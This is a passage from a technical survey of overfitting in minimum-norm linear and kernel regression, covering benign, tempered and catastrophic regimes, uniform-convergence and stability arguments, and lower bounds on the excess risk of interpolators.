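*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) divides overfitting that is not benign into two classes. It is tempered if the expected loss tends to a finite value above that of the best possible predictor, and catastrophic if the expected loss grows without bound. The noise term's class depends only on v. The term vanishes if v tends to 0, approaches a positive constant if v tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and grows without bound if v tends to 1.

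Benign overfitting also requires the signal term to vanish. With one fixed spectrum and infinitely many directions, it does so under mild conditions, and the decay of the variances decides the outcome:

| Variances | Limit of v | Limit of the noise term | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) | 0 | 0 | benign |
| i^(−1.1) | 0.09 | 0.1σ² | tempered |
| i^(−2) | 0.5 | σ² | tempered |
| e^(−i) | 1 | grows like nσ² | catastrophic |

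Mallinar and colleagues prove that, under the formula, the expected loss tends to ασ² for any power law λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, so the noise term tends to (α − 1)σ². They remark that such a simple answer may have a simpler derivation than theirs. Integration by parts gives one. For large n, the sum of the shares is proportional to ∫dx/(1 + x^α), and the sum of their squares is proportional to ∫dx/(1 + x^α)², with the same constant. Integrating the first by parts shows that the second is 1 − 1/α times as large. So v tends to 1 − 1/α, and v/(1 − v) tends to α − 1.

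More data does not remove this error. As n grows, κ falls and the interpolator learns more directions, but a power-law spectrum has the same shape at every scale, so the proportions of well-learned, partly learned and unlearned directions around κ stay the same.

The equation for κ also shows why fast decay is so harmful. The shares sum to n, so n(1 − v) equals the sum over all directions of the share learned times the share missed. Only directions that are partly learned contribute much to this sum. When λᵢ = e^(−i), just a few directions have variances near κ, and the sum is about 1 regardless of n. So v is about 1 − 1/n, and the formula gives a noise term of about (n − 1)σ². Benign overfitting instead needs a huge number of directions that the interpolator learns only slightly.

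These results apply to kernel regression, which is minimum-norm linear regression on a long or infinite list of functions of the raw measurements. The kernel measures the similarity of two data points by giving the inner product of their lists. In d dimensions, the Laplace kernel's variances decay like i^(−(d+1)/d), so the limiting noise term is σ²/d. Overfitting is therefore tempered in any fixed dimension and becomes milder as d increases. The Gaussian kernel's variances decay faster than any power of i, so its overfitting is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel whose variances decay slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed dimension.

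In their 2023 paper on the cost of overfitting, Zhou and colleagues generalize these examples to a criterion for a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to 0 as k grows, tempered if it tends to a positive finite limit, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. For a power law, k/r_k tends to α − 1, and the noise term is (α − 1)σ².

### The cost of interpolating compared with tuned ridge

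The interpolator's excess risk can be large because it fits the noise or because the problem is too hard for ridge regression with any penalty. To isolate the effect of fitting the noise, Zhou and colleagues divide the interpolator's expected loss by that of ridge regression with the best nonnegative penalty. Using the same formulas, they prove that this ratio is at most 1/(1 − v) for every θ*.

A ridge fit with penalty τ has expected loss (σ² + b_τ)/(1 − v_τ), where b_τ and v_τ are the values of b and v at that penalty. This is at least σ² + b_τ, because 1 − v_τ is at most 1. Raising τ raises κ, so the fit misses more of the signal and b_τ is at least b, its value at τ = 0. The expected loss of every ridge fit is therefore at least σ² + b, which is 1 − v times the interpolator's expected loss.

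For λᵢ = 1/i with p = 20,000 and n = 200, the bound is 1.18, so interpolation raises the expected loss by at most 18% for any signal. With no signal, the ratio is exactly 1/(1 − v), so no smaller bound can hold for every θ*. The bound can be loose when tuned ridge regression predicts badly. In the isotropic table, p/n = 5 gives a bound of 1.25, but the actual ratio is 5.25/5.19, or about 1.01.

With isotropic inputs and p/n = 100, the bound on the ratio is 1.01 even though the interpolator is hardly better than predicting zero. Fitting the noise adds almost nothing to the risk there, but no ridge penalty can recover a signal spread over so many directions of equal variance. A ratio close to 1 is therefore a weaker result than benign overfitting. Both losses in the ratio also include σ², so two predictors with excess risks of 0.02σ² and 0.001σ² have a loss ratio of only about 1.02.

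The restriction to nonnegative penalties is necessary. In the earlier example where Ns² equals n, a penalty of −550 lowered the expected loss from 1.26 to 1.16. The ratio of these losses is 1.09, which is larger than 1/(1 − v), or 1.01.

Zhou and colleagues apply their bound to kernels that depend only on the inner product of two raw inputs, with the inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. The variances come in blocks, one for each polynomial degree, and the block for degree m has about d^m directions. If n is far above d^m and far below d^(m+1), the blocks up to degree m form a head with far fewer than n directions. The remaining blocks have an effective rank far above n, so the cost of interpolating is close to 1. Under suitable conditions on the target, the interpolator learns the target's polynomial part up to degree m and misses the rest. When n is close to the size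 of a block, this guarantee no longer holds, and the expected loss can have a separate peak near each such n, a pattern called multiple descent.

### Which changes in the covariance matter

The formula for v explains why the nearly equal covariance matrices of Laitinen Imanov and colleagues, mentioned earlier, have such different noise terms. In the original spectrum, one direction has variance 1 and n² directions have variance 1/n². There are so many weak directions, all with equal variance, that v tends to zero. The altered spectrum raises n of the weak variances from 1/n² to 1/n. Only about one direction in n changes, and no variance changes by more than 1/n, which is small compared with the largest variance of 1, but the noise term now tends to about 0.17σ².

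The n altered directions have moved from far below κ to just below it. If κ = K/n, the equation for κ becomes

1/(1 + K) + 1/K = 1

in the limit, and its solution is the golden ratio, K ≈ 1.618. The interpolator learns a share of 1/(1 + K) ≈ 0.38 in each of the n altered directions. Squaring this share gives v ≈ 0.146, and v/(1 − v) ≈ 0.171. With n = 100, changing 100 of the 10,001 variances from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises the noise term from 0.02σ² to 0.19σ².

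To find which variances matter, write sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) for the share learned in direction i. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues show that a small relative change δ in λᵢ changes v by

(2/n) sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)(sᵢ − s̄)δ,

where s̄ is the average share, weighted by sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). The product sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is small unless λᵢ is close to κ, so a variance a thousand times above or below κ has almost no individual influence. Increasing a variance raises v if the direction's share is above s̄ and lowers v if it is below. For λᵢ = 1/i with p = 20,000 and n = 200, s̄ is about 0.09. Raising any of the first 300 or so variances therefore makes the noise term larger, while raising a later one makes it smaller.

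Several kinds of change are harmless to a benign noise term:

- Multiplying all variances by the same number leaves v unchanged.
- Changing far fewer than n directions has a negligible effect, however large the change, by the 3k/n bound described earlier. The authors also show that no bound below k/n is possible in general.
- Moving many variances is safe if the absolute changes in their logarithms add up to far less than n. The change in v is at most 8/(27n) times that total.

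In the harmful example, n logarithms each change by ln n, so the total change is n ln n and the last guarantee doesn't apply. For the signal term to stay small too, only a little of the signal's variance can move from directions above κ to directions near or below it.

### What the formulas assume about the inputs

Hastie and colleagues assume that the rescaled coordinates vᵢᵀx/√λᵢ, or more generally the entries of Σ^(−1/2)x, are independent and have light tails. They also require p/n to stay within fixed limits and away from 1, and the variances to stay between positive constants. They prove that the formula's error for the interpolator is at most of order n^(−1/7). This is an absolute error, so it can exceed the excess risk when overfitting is benign.

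Cheng and Montanari remove much of this restriction. They bound the error relative to the predicted noise and signal terms for any p, including infinity, provided that the variances have a finite sum. The entries of Σ^(−1/2)x may depend on each other if every convex function of them that changes at a bounded rate stays close to its mean. Their theorem for the interpolator also requires that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n not be too small compared with κ. For the signal term, it requires Σᵢ θᵢ*²/λᵢ to be finite, though they believe only their proof needs this condition. The same formula applies whether p is treated as fixed or as growing with n, so someone with n = 1,000 and p = 50, for example, doesn't have to choose between these limits.

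The same risk formulas can hold when the inputs are not independent. Hastie et al. build p dependent inputs by applying a nonlinear function to random combinations of Gaussian variables, as in one layer of a neural network with random weights. If the nonlinear function has no constant or linear part, the limiting noise term is still σ²/(γ − 1), as for independent isotropic inputs. The signal term also agrees when θ* has a random direction. Mallinar et al. and Zhou et al. assume that replacing their kernels' features with Gaussian features of the same covariance would not change the expected loss.

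That assumption cannot hold for every distribution, because the formulas depend on the inputs only through Σ. Tsigler and Bartlett's example, which multiplies each input vector by either √2 or 0, has the same covariance as the original data but usually allows no exact fit. The formula can also be wrong for real features. After one alteration to features of handwritten digits, Laitinen Imanov and colleagues measured v ≈ 0.78, whereas the formula gave 0.53.

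## Proofs through the norm of the interpolator

The bounds and formulas so far start from the explicit expression for θ̂. Classical learning theory instead bounds the gap between training error and expected loss for every predictor in a class that very probably contains the learned one. This approach, called uniform convergence, needs no formula for θ̂ and also covers predictors that resemble it. Several papers showed that the usual forms of uniform convergence cannot explain benign overfitting. A later paper explained it with uniform convergence by considering only interpolators with a small norm.

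### A gap that never closes

In classical problems the gap tends to zero as n grows, so a constant factor in the bound does little harm. For example, a bound of 100/√n is weak at n = 1,000 but still tends to zero. An interpolator's gap never falls below σ², so a bound on it proves that overfitting is benign only if the bound tends to exactly σ². In the worked example, a bound of 2σ² would allow an expected loss of 2, the same as always predicting zero.

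Standard tools give bounds that are too large by much more than a factor of two. In their 2020 paper, Zhou and colleagues try a bound based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of predictors can fit random signs. For linear predictors of length at most B, this complexity is at most √(B² tr(Σ)/n). If B is the typical length of the interpolator, the square of this expression tends to σ², the right size, in the strong-and-weak model when S, the total variance of the weak directions, grows more slowly than n. But the usual theorem multiplies the complexity by the steepest slope of the loss. For squared loss, this slope grows with the largest label and the largest prediction, which both increase without limit as n grows. An older bound by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari avoids the slope but has a factor of 200,000 log³ n. Zhou and colleagues also quote a 2019 talk in which Mikhail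 Belkin said of sufficiently tight bounds that there was "no reason they should exist".

### Training sets with the noise reversed

Shrinking the class may not tighten the bound enough to make it useful. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that the bound can be useless even when they shrink the class as far as possible, to only the predictors that the algorithm produces on typical training sets.

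Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels y = ±1. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part with very many independent Gaussian coordinates whose variances sum to 32. One gradient step from zero makes the weight vector the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. At a new point, the signal contributes 4 to the product of the output and the label, and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. At a training point, the weights include that point's own noise, which adds about 32 to the product, for a total of about 36.

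Suppose we reverse the noise part of every training input and keep the signal and the labels. The total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these points wrong. But the reversed training set is as likely as the original. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every predictor. Some original set and its reversal therefore both remain. The classifier learned from the original has almost no expected error but an error of 1 on the reversal, so the uniform bound is close to 1.

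Zhou and colleagues' 2020 paper adapts the construction to regression. Suppose the labels are pure noise and all directions are weak. Let θ̃ be the interpolator for the inputs −X, so that −Xθ̃ = y. On the original training set, θ̃ predicts −y, so its residuals are 2y and its training error is about 4σ². Its expected loss is close to σ², so the two differ by about 3σ², three times what a proof of benign overfitting needs. The result still holds with a strong block if one reverses only the weak inputs, because a few strong directions cannot offset n wrong predictions. The result also covers many interpolators that minimize other norms. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, prove a related result for the minimum-norm interpolator, with 1.5σ² in place of 3σ².

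In these constructions, the predictor that breaks the bound has a high training error and a low expected loss, and a guarantee of good predictions doesn't need to exclude such a predictor. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) makes this criticism. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only bounds on the absolute gap, but reply that existing techniques all bound the absolute gap. Whenever overfitting is benign, a one-sided bound holds trivially for the class of all predictors with expected loss barely above σ², but showing that θ̂ belongs to this class is the original problem.

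Limiting the norm alone doesn't help either. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the strong-and-weak model, the largest absolute gap among all predictors with norm at most that of θ̂ grows without bound, at a rate of about σ²√(n/S). They expect the same for the one-sided gap but do not prove it. A predictor in this class can put a large weight on a strong direction and use the weights on weak directions to cancel part of its effect at the training points only.

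### Bounds computed from the learned model

Bartlett and Long study upper bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the learned parameter vector, the sample size and the permitted probability of failure. They require each bound to hold for every distribution with sufficiently light tails, and to grow by at most a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles. They prove that every such bound is sometimes very loose. On a sequence of problems with Gaussian inputs, the excess risk falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

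The proof compares two problems that lead to the same learned vectors. Both start from Gaussian inputs with one strong direction and about n² weak ones. In the first problem, only 2n inputs, drawn from this distribution, can occur. A training set of about 1.39n examples then contains about n different inputs, some of them several times. About 35% of the possible inputs appear exactly once. At each of these, θ̂ reproduces a single noisy label, and a new label has independent noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ². The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.35σ².

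When an input appears several times, the least-squares fit passes through the average of its labels, so merging the repeats into one example with the average label leaves θ̂ unchanged. In the second problem, every input is a fresh Gaussian draw, and each label is the average of a random number of noisy labels. Its training sets have the same distribution as the merged ones, so θ̂ has the same distribution in both problems. But in the second problem new inputs never coincide with old ones, and overfitting is benign. A bound computed from θ̂ takes essentially the same values in both problems. It must be large to be valid in the first, so it is also large in the second. The condition on sample sizes covers the difference between 1.39n and n.

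A useful bound must therefore depend on something else, such as the training error, the noise level or the distribution of the inputs. Estimating the spectrum from the data is also difficult. Bartlett and Long point out that when overfitting is benign, all but a small fraction of the sample covariance's eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other, whatever the true small eigenvalues are.

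### Short and exact at the same time

Zhou and colleagues' 2020 paper proposes a class of predictors that fit the training set exactly and have a small norm. Together these properties are enough for the proof, though neither is enough alone. In the strong-and-weak model, the largest expected loss among interpolators whose norm is at most α times that of the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂ tends to α²σ². An interpolator with a norm 10% larger than the minimum therefore has an expected loss of at most about 1.21σ².

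A short calculation explains the result. Every interpolator is θ̂ + v with Xv = 0, and v is perpendicular to θ̂, so an interpolator of norm at most α‖θ̂‖ has ‖v‖² at most (α² − 1)‖θ̂‖², or about (α² − 1)σ²n/S. The worst v lies along the highest-variance direction orthogonal to every training input. We can construct such a direction by taking a unit vector along a high-variance feature and adding weights on the low-variance features to cancel its effect at every training point. These weights must have squared length about n/S. The combined vector has variance about 1 and squared length 1 + n/S, so its variance per unit of squared length is about S/(n + S), which is close to S/n when S is much smaller than n. Multiplying this by the bound on ‖v‖² gives (α² − 1)σ², which adds to the error of σ² that θ̂ already has, for a total of about α²σ².

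Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the idea to any covariance, provided that the inputs are Gaussian. Choose any k, and let S now be the total variance beyond the first k directions. With high probability, every interpolator of length at most B, where B is at least ‖θ*‖, satisfies

expected loss ≤ (1 + γ)B²S/n.

The correction γ is at most a constant times √(k/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/r_k), where δ is the probability of failure. The bound is its leading term times 1 + γ, and this factor tends to 1.

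### The Gaussian comparison step

To see where B²S/n comes from, take k = 0, so that S = tr(Σ), and write X = ZΣ^(1/2), where Z is an n × p matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries. Let u = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ*). The expected loss of θ is then σ² + ‖u‖², and θ interpolates exactly when Zu = ε. The problem is to find the largest ‖u‖² among the u that satisfy these n random equations and come from a θ of length at most B.

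A vector a of n multipliers turns the constraint into part of the objective:

max over u, min over a, of ‖u‖² + aᵀ(Zu − ε).

If Zu differs from ε, the minimum over a is minus infinity, so only interpolators count. The difficulty is the term aᵀZu, which contains np random numbers. Gordon's theorem, a result from 1985 on Gaussian processes, permits replacing it with

‖a‖hᵀu + ‖u‖gᵀa,

where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and p entries. The probability that the original maximum exceeds a given value is at most twice the probability that the new one reaches it. An upper bound for the simpler problem therefore carries over.

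In the simpler problem, minimizing over a leaves a single constraint,

‖ ‖u‖g − ε ‖ ≤ hᵀu.

The vectors g and ε are nearly perpendicular, with squared lengths close to n and nσ². The left side squared is therefore about n(‖u‖² + σ²), which is n times the expected loss. So

expected loss ≤ (hᵀu)²/n, approximately.

Finally, hᵀu equals (Σ^(1/2)h)ᵀ(θ − θ*), and Σ^(1/2)h has the same distribution as a new input x. Its inner product with θ is at most B‖x‖, and ‖x‖² is close to tr(Σ) when the effective rank is high. The θ* term is usually negligible. This gives B² tr(Σ)/n.

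A few strong directions would make ‖x‖² fluctuate and tr(Σ) unnecessarily large. Koehler and colleagues therefore apply the comparison only to the tail and treat the k head directions as in ordinary regression. This replaces tr(Σ) with S in the bound but adds the term √(k/n) to γ.

### The length of the interpolator

The bound is useful only if some interpolator is short. One way to build one is to add to θ* the shortest vector that fits the noise alone. When the tail's Gram matrix is close to S times the identity, that vector has squared length of about σ²n/S. Koehler and colleagues obtain

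‖θ̂‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖ + σ√((1 + η)n/S),

where η is small if r_k and n are large and n/R_k is small. They prove this with a second comparison theorem, which requires a convex problem and gives bounds in the opposite direction. The proof therefore also works for norms that have no explicit formula for the interpolator.

In the comparison problem, the weights that fit the noise also add to the expected loss, so they must be longer to compensate. Their squared length rises from σ²n/S to about (σ²n/S)/(1 − n/R_k), where R_k is the second effective rank. This estimate diverges as R_k falls toward n.

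Substituting the length into the bound gives

expected loss ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + η)(σ + ‖θ*‖√(S/n))².

The right side tends to σ² if k/n, n/R_k and ‖θ*‖²S/n all tend to zero for some choice of k. These are essentially the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues' general theorem, except that the tail's variance S replaces the total variance. Tsigler and Bartlett's analysis also contains this improvement. The rate is slower because √(k/n) replaces k/n.

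### Checking the product on the worked example

In the strong-and-weak model, θ* and the vector that fits the noise are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of θ̂ is about the sum of their squared lengths, ‖θ*‖² + σ²n/S. Multiplying this by S/n gives σ² + ‖θ*‖²S/n. With n = 1,000, S = 100 and σ² = ‖θ*‖² = 1, the result is 1.1, while the actual expected loss is about 1.03. The general theorem adds the lengths before squaring, so its leading term is (1 + √0.1)² ≈ 1.73.

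The next table computes ‖θ̂‖²S/n from the typical length of θ̂ in each of the four earlier settings.

| Setting | Squared length of θ̂ | S | ‖θ̂‖²S/n | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, N = 100,000, s² = 0.001 | 10.9 | 100 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| s² raised to 1 | 0.020 | 100,000 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| N cut to 1,100 | 9,080 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| k raised to 500 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.66 | 1.61 |

In the first three rows, the product is close to the expected loss, even though the interpolator predicts badly in two of them, with enormous weights in one and tiny weights in the other. For pure noise and N equal variances, both quantities are about σ²N/(N − n), so the leading term is nearly tight.

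The loss of 0.66 in the last row is impossible, since no predictor can have an expected loss that low when σ² is 1. The leading term omits γ, which is far from negligible when there are half as many strong directions as data points. Even in the first row, the theorem does not formally apply with the constant that Koehler and colleagues prove (at most 66), because γ would be larger than 6 and the theorem requires it to be at most 1.

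The leading term is also more useful for showing that overfitting is benign than for estimating the excess risk that remains. In the first row, it gives 0.09, about three times the true value of 0.027.

### Does this rescue uniform convergence?

Koehler and colleagues present their result as proof that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting. One can object that the class depends on the training labels, because it contains only predictors with zero training error. If B equals ‖θ̂‖, the class shrinks to θ̂ alone, and a uniform bound over one predictor is just a bound on its expected loss. Zhou and colleagues conceded in 2020 that this notion is weaker than the usual one, but pointed out that Leslie Valiant's founding 1984 work on learnability used it and that textbooks still start from it. But those classical results concern labels without noise, where the gap does close.

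Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, largely answer the objection about zero training error. For Gaussian data, and apart from small corrections, they prove that every linear predictor θ satisfies

expected loss ≤ (√(training error) + ‖θ‖√(S/n))².

The bound holds for all norms at once, so it can use the measured norm of θ̂. This bound replaces the old factor of 200,000 log³ n with exactly 1. When the labels are pure noise, the predictor cθ̂, with c between 0 and 1, has training error (1 − c)²σ² and a norm term of about cσ, so the bound is σ² for every c. As c rises from 0 to 1, the gap between training error and expected loss grows from zero to σ², and the bound tracks this gap exactly. The same theory covers ridge regression and recovers the exact limiting risk of ordinary least squares.

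This bound is consistent with the negative results. The reversed training sets show that bounds on the absolute gap fail, but this one is one-sided and loosens as training error rises. Koehler and colleagues also note that Bartlett and Long's theorem does not cover bounds that use the training error or the noise level. Whether the new argument counts as uniform convergence depends mostly on how the term is defined.

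The restriction to Gaussian inputs is a more serious limit. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem allows any subgaussian distribution with independent coordinates, while Gordon's theorem requires a Gaussian matrix. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold much more widely, but light tails alone cannot guarantee one. In Bartlett and Long's problem with repeated inputs, ‖θ̂‖² times the tail variance, divided by the number of training examples, is about 0.6σ², which is less than the expected loss of any predictor.

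The approach mainly adds information about predictors other than θ̂. The trace formula for the noise term applies only to θ̂, but an optimizer that stops early or starts slightly away from zero finds a different vector. The norm bound shows that such a vector also predicts well if it fits the data and is not much longer than θ̂. The approach still needs the spectral calculation, because estimating the length of θ̂ requires the same effective ranks.

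Negrea and colleagues defend uniform convergence differently. They apply it to a substitute predictor θ̂₀, the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels without their noise. On the training inputs, θ̂₀ agrees with θ*, so its training error on the noisy labels is ‖ε‖²/n. Averaged over the noise, the expected loss of θ̂ is the sum of three parts:

- the training error of θ̂₀, which averages σ²;
- the gap between the expected loss and the training error of θ̂₀, which averages to the signal term;
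- the difference between the expected losses of θ̂ and θ̂₀, which is the noise term.

In the worked example, the three parts are 1, 0.008 and 0.018. Uniform convergence handles the second part because θ̂₀ is never longer than θ*, so the class of possible substitutes is small. For the third, Negrea and colleagues use Bartlett and colleagues' trace bound. The argument therefore explains why the signal survives but not why fitting the noise is harmless. Negrea and colleagues first claimed slightly weaker conditions than Bartlett and colleagues, but withdrew the claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error. Koehler and colleagues object that this approach doesn't identify low norm as the reason for good predictions or cover other interpolators.

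### Replacing one data point

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the learned predictor's loss on any example. On average, the gap between training error and expected loss equals the increase in loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it in the training set, so stable algorithms have a small gap.

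That identity rules out a small stability bound for any interpolator of noisy labels. An example's loss is zero while it is in the training set. After another example replaces it, it is a new point, with an expected loss of at least σ². The loss therefore rises by at least σ² on average, for every n. In the worked example, the loss at the replaced point rises from 0 to about 1.03, while the prediction at a typical new point moves by less than 0.01σ. Stability in the usual sense requires small changes everywhere, including at the replaced point.

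Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion for a quantity that tracks how the effect of replacing one example grows or shrinks during training. If this quantity is small, so is the gap. Katende argues that the quantity cannot be uniformly small in some cases of benign overfitting, because replacing an example changes the predictor along directions that matter at particular points but contribute little to the average loss. The proof is only a sketch and covers only this type of worst-case stability.

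Katende's experiments do not test the claim. They use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 parameters and a noise variance of 0.0625. In the gradient-descent runs with different step sizes, the training error ends at about 0.065, so the fitted models are far from interpolating the training data.

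## Lower bounds and counterexamples

Any interpolator of noisy labels must have at least a certain amount of error on new data, and this minimum is small only when the model has many parameters. The positive results also assume a linear true relation, inputs with very many weak directions, and usually the Euclidean norm. If one of these assumptions fails, some excess risk can remain however much data is added.

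### A cost that every interpolator pays

An interpolator's parameter error has to reproduce the noise on the training inputs. As in the Gaussian comparison step, this means Zu = ε, where Z = XΣ^(−1/2) and u = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ*), and the excess risk is ‖u‖². The shortest u that solves these n equations has squared length εᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε. Averaging over the noise gives

average excess risk of any interpolator ≥ σ² tr[(ZZᵀ)⁻¹].

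The expected value of this bound over random training sets is at least σ²n/p, and for Gaussian inputs it is exactly σ²n/(p − n − 1). The interpolator that attains the bound adds Σ^(−1/2)Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε to θ*, so computing it requires knowing θ*. The lower bound of Muthukumar and colleagues mentioned earlier is of the same kind.

The bound does not depend on the covariance. With Gaussian inputs and p = 2n, no method of choosing an interpolator achieves an expected excess risk below about σ², however favourable the spectrum. In the worked example with ten strong and 100,000 weak directions, the bound is 0.010σ². The minimum-norm interpolator's noise term was 0.018σ², so no other interpolator could do much better there.

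For other spectra the bound is far too low. If λᵢ = e^(−i) with infinitely many directions, the bound is zero, while the minimum-norm interpolator's noise term grows like nσ². An interpolator chosen with knowledge of θ* could fit the noise by putting enormous weights on directions of tiny variance, with little effect on test error. Minimizing the norm rules out such weights, so the minimum-norm interpolator needs a large effective rank as well as a large p.

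### Rare training sets with very large errors

These bounds concern averages over training sets. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study how often the excess risk, averaged over the noise, is far above its typical value. They take isotropic inputs, for which Z = X, and start from the identity

tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] = Σᵢ 1/Dᵢ²,

where Dᵢ is the distance from the i-th training input to the span of the others. Suppose that two training inputs nearly coincide but their labels contain different noise. An exact fit must then change steeply between them, which takes large weights.

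The span of the other n − 1 inputs leaves p − n + 1 directions free. A training input lies within a small distance a of that span only if its components in all these directions are small at once, which has probability of order a^(p−n+1). For fixed n and p, the probability that the excess risk exceeds a large value t is therefore at least a constant times

t^(−(p−n+1)/2).

The bound holds for every interpolating rule if the input coordinates are independent and their density near zero stays above a positive constant. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the probability is also at most a constant times the same expression if the density is bounded.

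With p = n + 1, the exponent is 1 and the expected excess risk is infinite. With p = n + 2, the expected excess risk is finite but its variance is infinite. Zhu and Lu checked the exponents by drawing 200,000 random Gaussian matrices for each of four sizes, with 6 training points and 6, 7, 9 or 11 parameters. They measured exponents of 0.495, 1.014, 2.105 and 3.290, compared with predictions of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. In the most extreme draws, the smallest eigenvalue accounted for nearly all of the trace.

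The paper presents this as a weakness of interpolation that average risk does not show. How much it matters depends on p − n. If p/n tends to γ > 1, the probability that the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk exceeds its limit by any fixed amount falls like exp(−½(γ − 1)n ln n), to leading order in the exponent. Ridge regression with a penalty proportional to n reduces this probability to at most exp(−cn²) for some constant c > 0. But at n = 100 and p = 200, the leading-order estimate for the interpolator is about e^(−230). Heavy tails are therefore a practical concern only when p exceeds n by a few parameters, where the typical excess risk is also large.

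### Training error, model size and excess risk

A predictor can also fit part of the noise. Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss of Linear Predictors*, prove that a linear predictor with low excess risk either has training error close to the noise level or has many more parameters than an exact fit requires.

A short argument gives a bound of this type. Let r = y − Xθ be the vector of training residuals, so that Zu = ε − r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

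‖u‖² ‖Zᵀε‖² ≥ (εᵀ(ε − r))².

The expected value of ‖Zᵀε‖² is σ²np. If T is the expected training error, the expected value of εᵀr is at most nσ√T. When T is at most σ², these facts and a second use of the same inequality give

expected excess risk ≥ (n/p)(σ − √T)².

This holds for any method of choosing θ and any input distribution with full-rank covariance. The next table shows the lowest expected training error that the bound allows when the expected excess risk is 0.01σ².

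| p/n | Lowest expected training error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81σ² |
| 2 | 0.74σ² |
| 10 | 0.47σ² |
| 50 | 0.09σ² |
| 100 | 0 |

A model with twice as many parameters as data points can predict this well only if it leaves most of the noise unfitted. To predict this well while fitting the data exactly, a model needs at least a hundred times as many parameters as data points. The bound doesn't guarantee that any method succeeds at these sizes, and it gives no reason to prefer fitting the noise, since a predictor with T = σ² satisfies it at every p.

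### When leaving the noise unfitted is costly

In one setting, however, a good predictor must fit the labels much more closely than the noise level. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, study linear regression with p/n near a constant above 1. They find that, as σ² tends to zero, any estimator whose training error is at least a certain constant times σ⁴ is suboptimal, and that above this threshold its prediction error grows at least in proportion to its training error. When σ² is small, σ⁴ is far below σ².

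Ridge regression shows where σ⁴ comes from. Take isotropic inputs and a θ* of length 1 in a random direction, for which the best penalty is τ = pσ². The training residuals are τ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y. Averaged over θ* and the noise, yyᵀ is (XXᵀ + τI)/p, so the average training error is

(τ²/(np)) tr[(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹] ≈ σ⁴γ/(γ − 1),

where γ = p/n and the approximation holds for small σ². The next table uses the large-sample formulas with γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01.

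| Predictor | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 0.5100 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Ridge with training error equal to σ² | 0.01 | 0.5209 |

The best ridge fit has a training error about one-fiftieth of the noise variance. Fitting the labels exactly gives an excess risk only 0.0004 above the best value, whereas a penalty large enough to leave a training error of σ² gives one 0.011 above it. The larger penalty shrinks the signal along with the noise, and here the signal makes up much more of the labels than the noise does.

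None of these predictors comes close to the best linear predictor, because 1,000 data points, for example, cannot determine 2,000 equally important parameters. Leaving the noise unfitted increases prediction error when the noise is weak and the signal is spread over more directions than there are data points. It does not do so in the worked example, where the signal lies in ten known directions and least squares on those ten inputs predicts better than the interpolator despite a training error of 0.99σ².

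### When the true relation is not linear

A best linear predictor exists even when the true relation is nonlinear, but most theorems about benign overfitting assume that the relation is linear. Shamir (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, drops this assumption and finds that the minimum-norm interpolator generally converges to a linear predictor other than the best one.

His inputs have a head x_H with a fixed number of coordinates and any distribution, and a high-dimensional tail x_T. The tails of different training inputs are almost perpendicular, so the tail's Gram matrix is close to diagonal, with the squared lengths ‖x_T‖² on the diagonal. As in Lecué and Shang's description of the head, the interpolator chooses head weights that make the remaining residuals cheap to fit with tail weights. A residual at a training point with a short tail takes larger tail weights to fit.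 The head weights therefore solve a weighted least-squares problem in which each training point counts in proportion to 1/‖x_T‖², and they converge to

E[x_H x_Hᵀ/‖x_T‖²]⁻¹ E[y x_H/‖x_T‖²].

If the tail is uncorrelated with both the head and the label, the best linear predictor has head weights E[x_H x_Hᵀ]⁻¹E[y x_H], without the weighting.

Shamir illustrates the difference with a single head input x₁, uniform between −a and a, and labels y = exp(x₁). Each tail input is an independent Gaussian variable multiplied by √(y/(p − 1)), so the squared length of the tail is close to y. The regression has no constant term.

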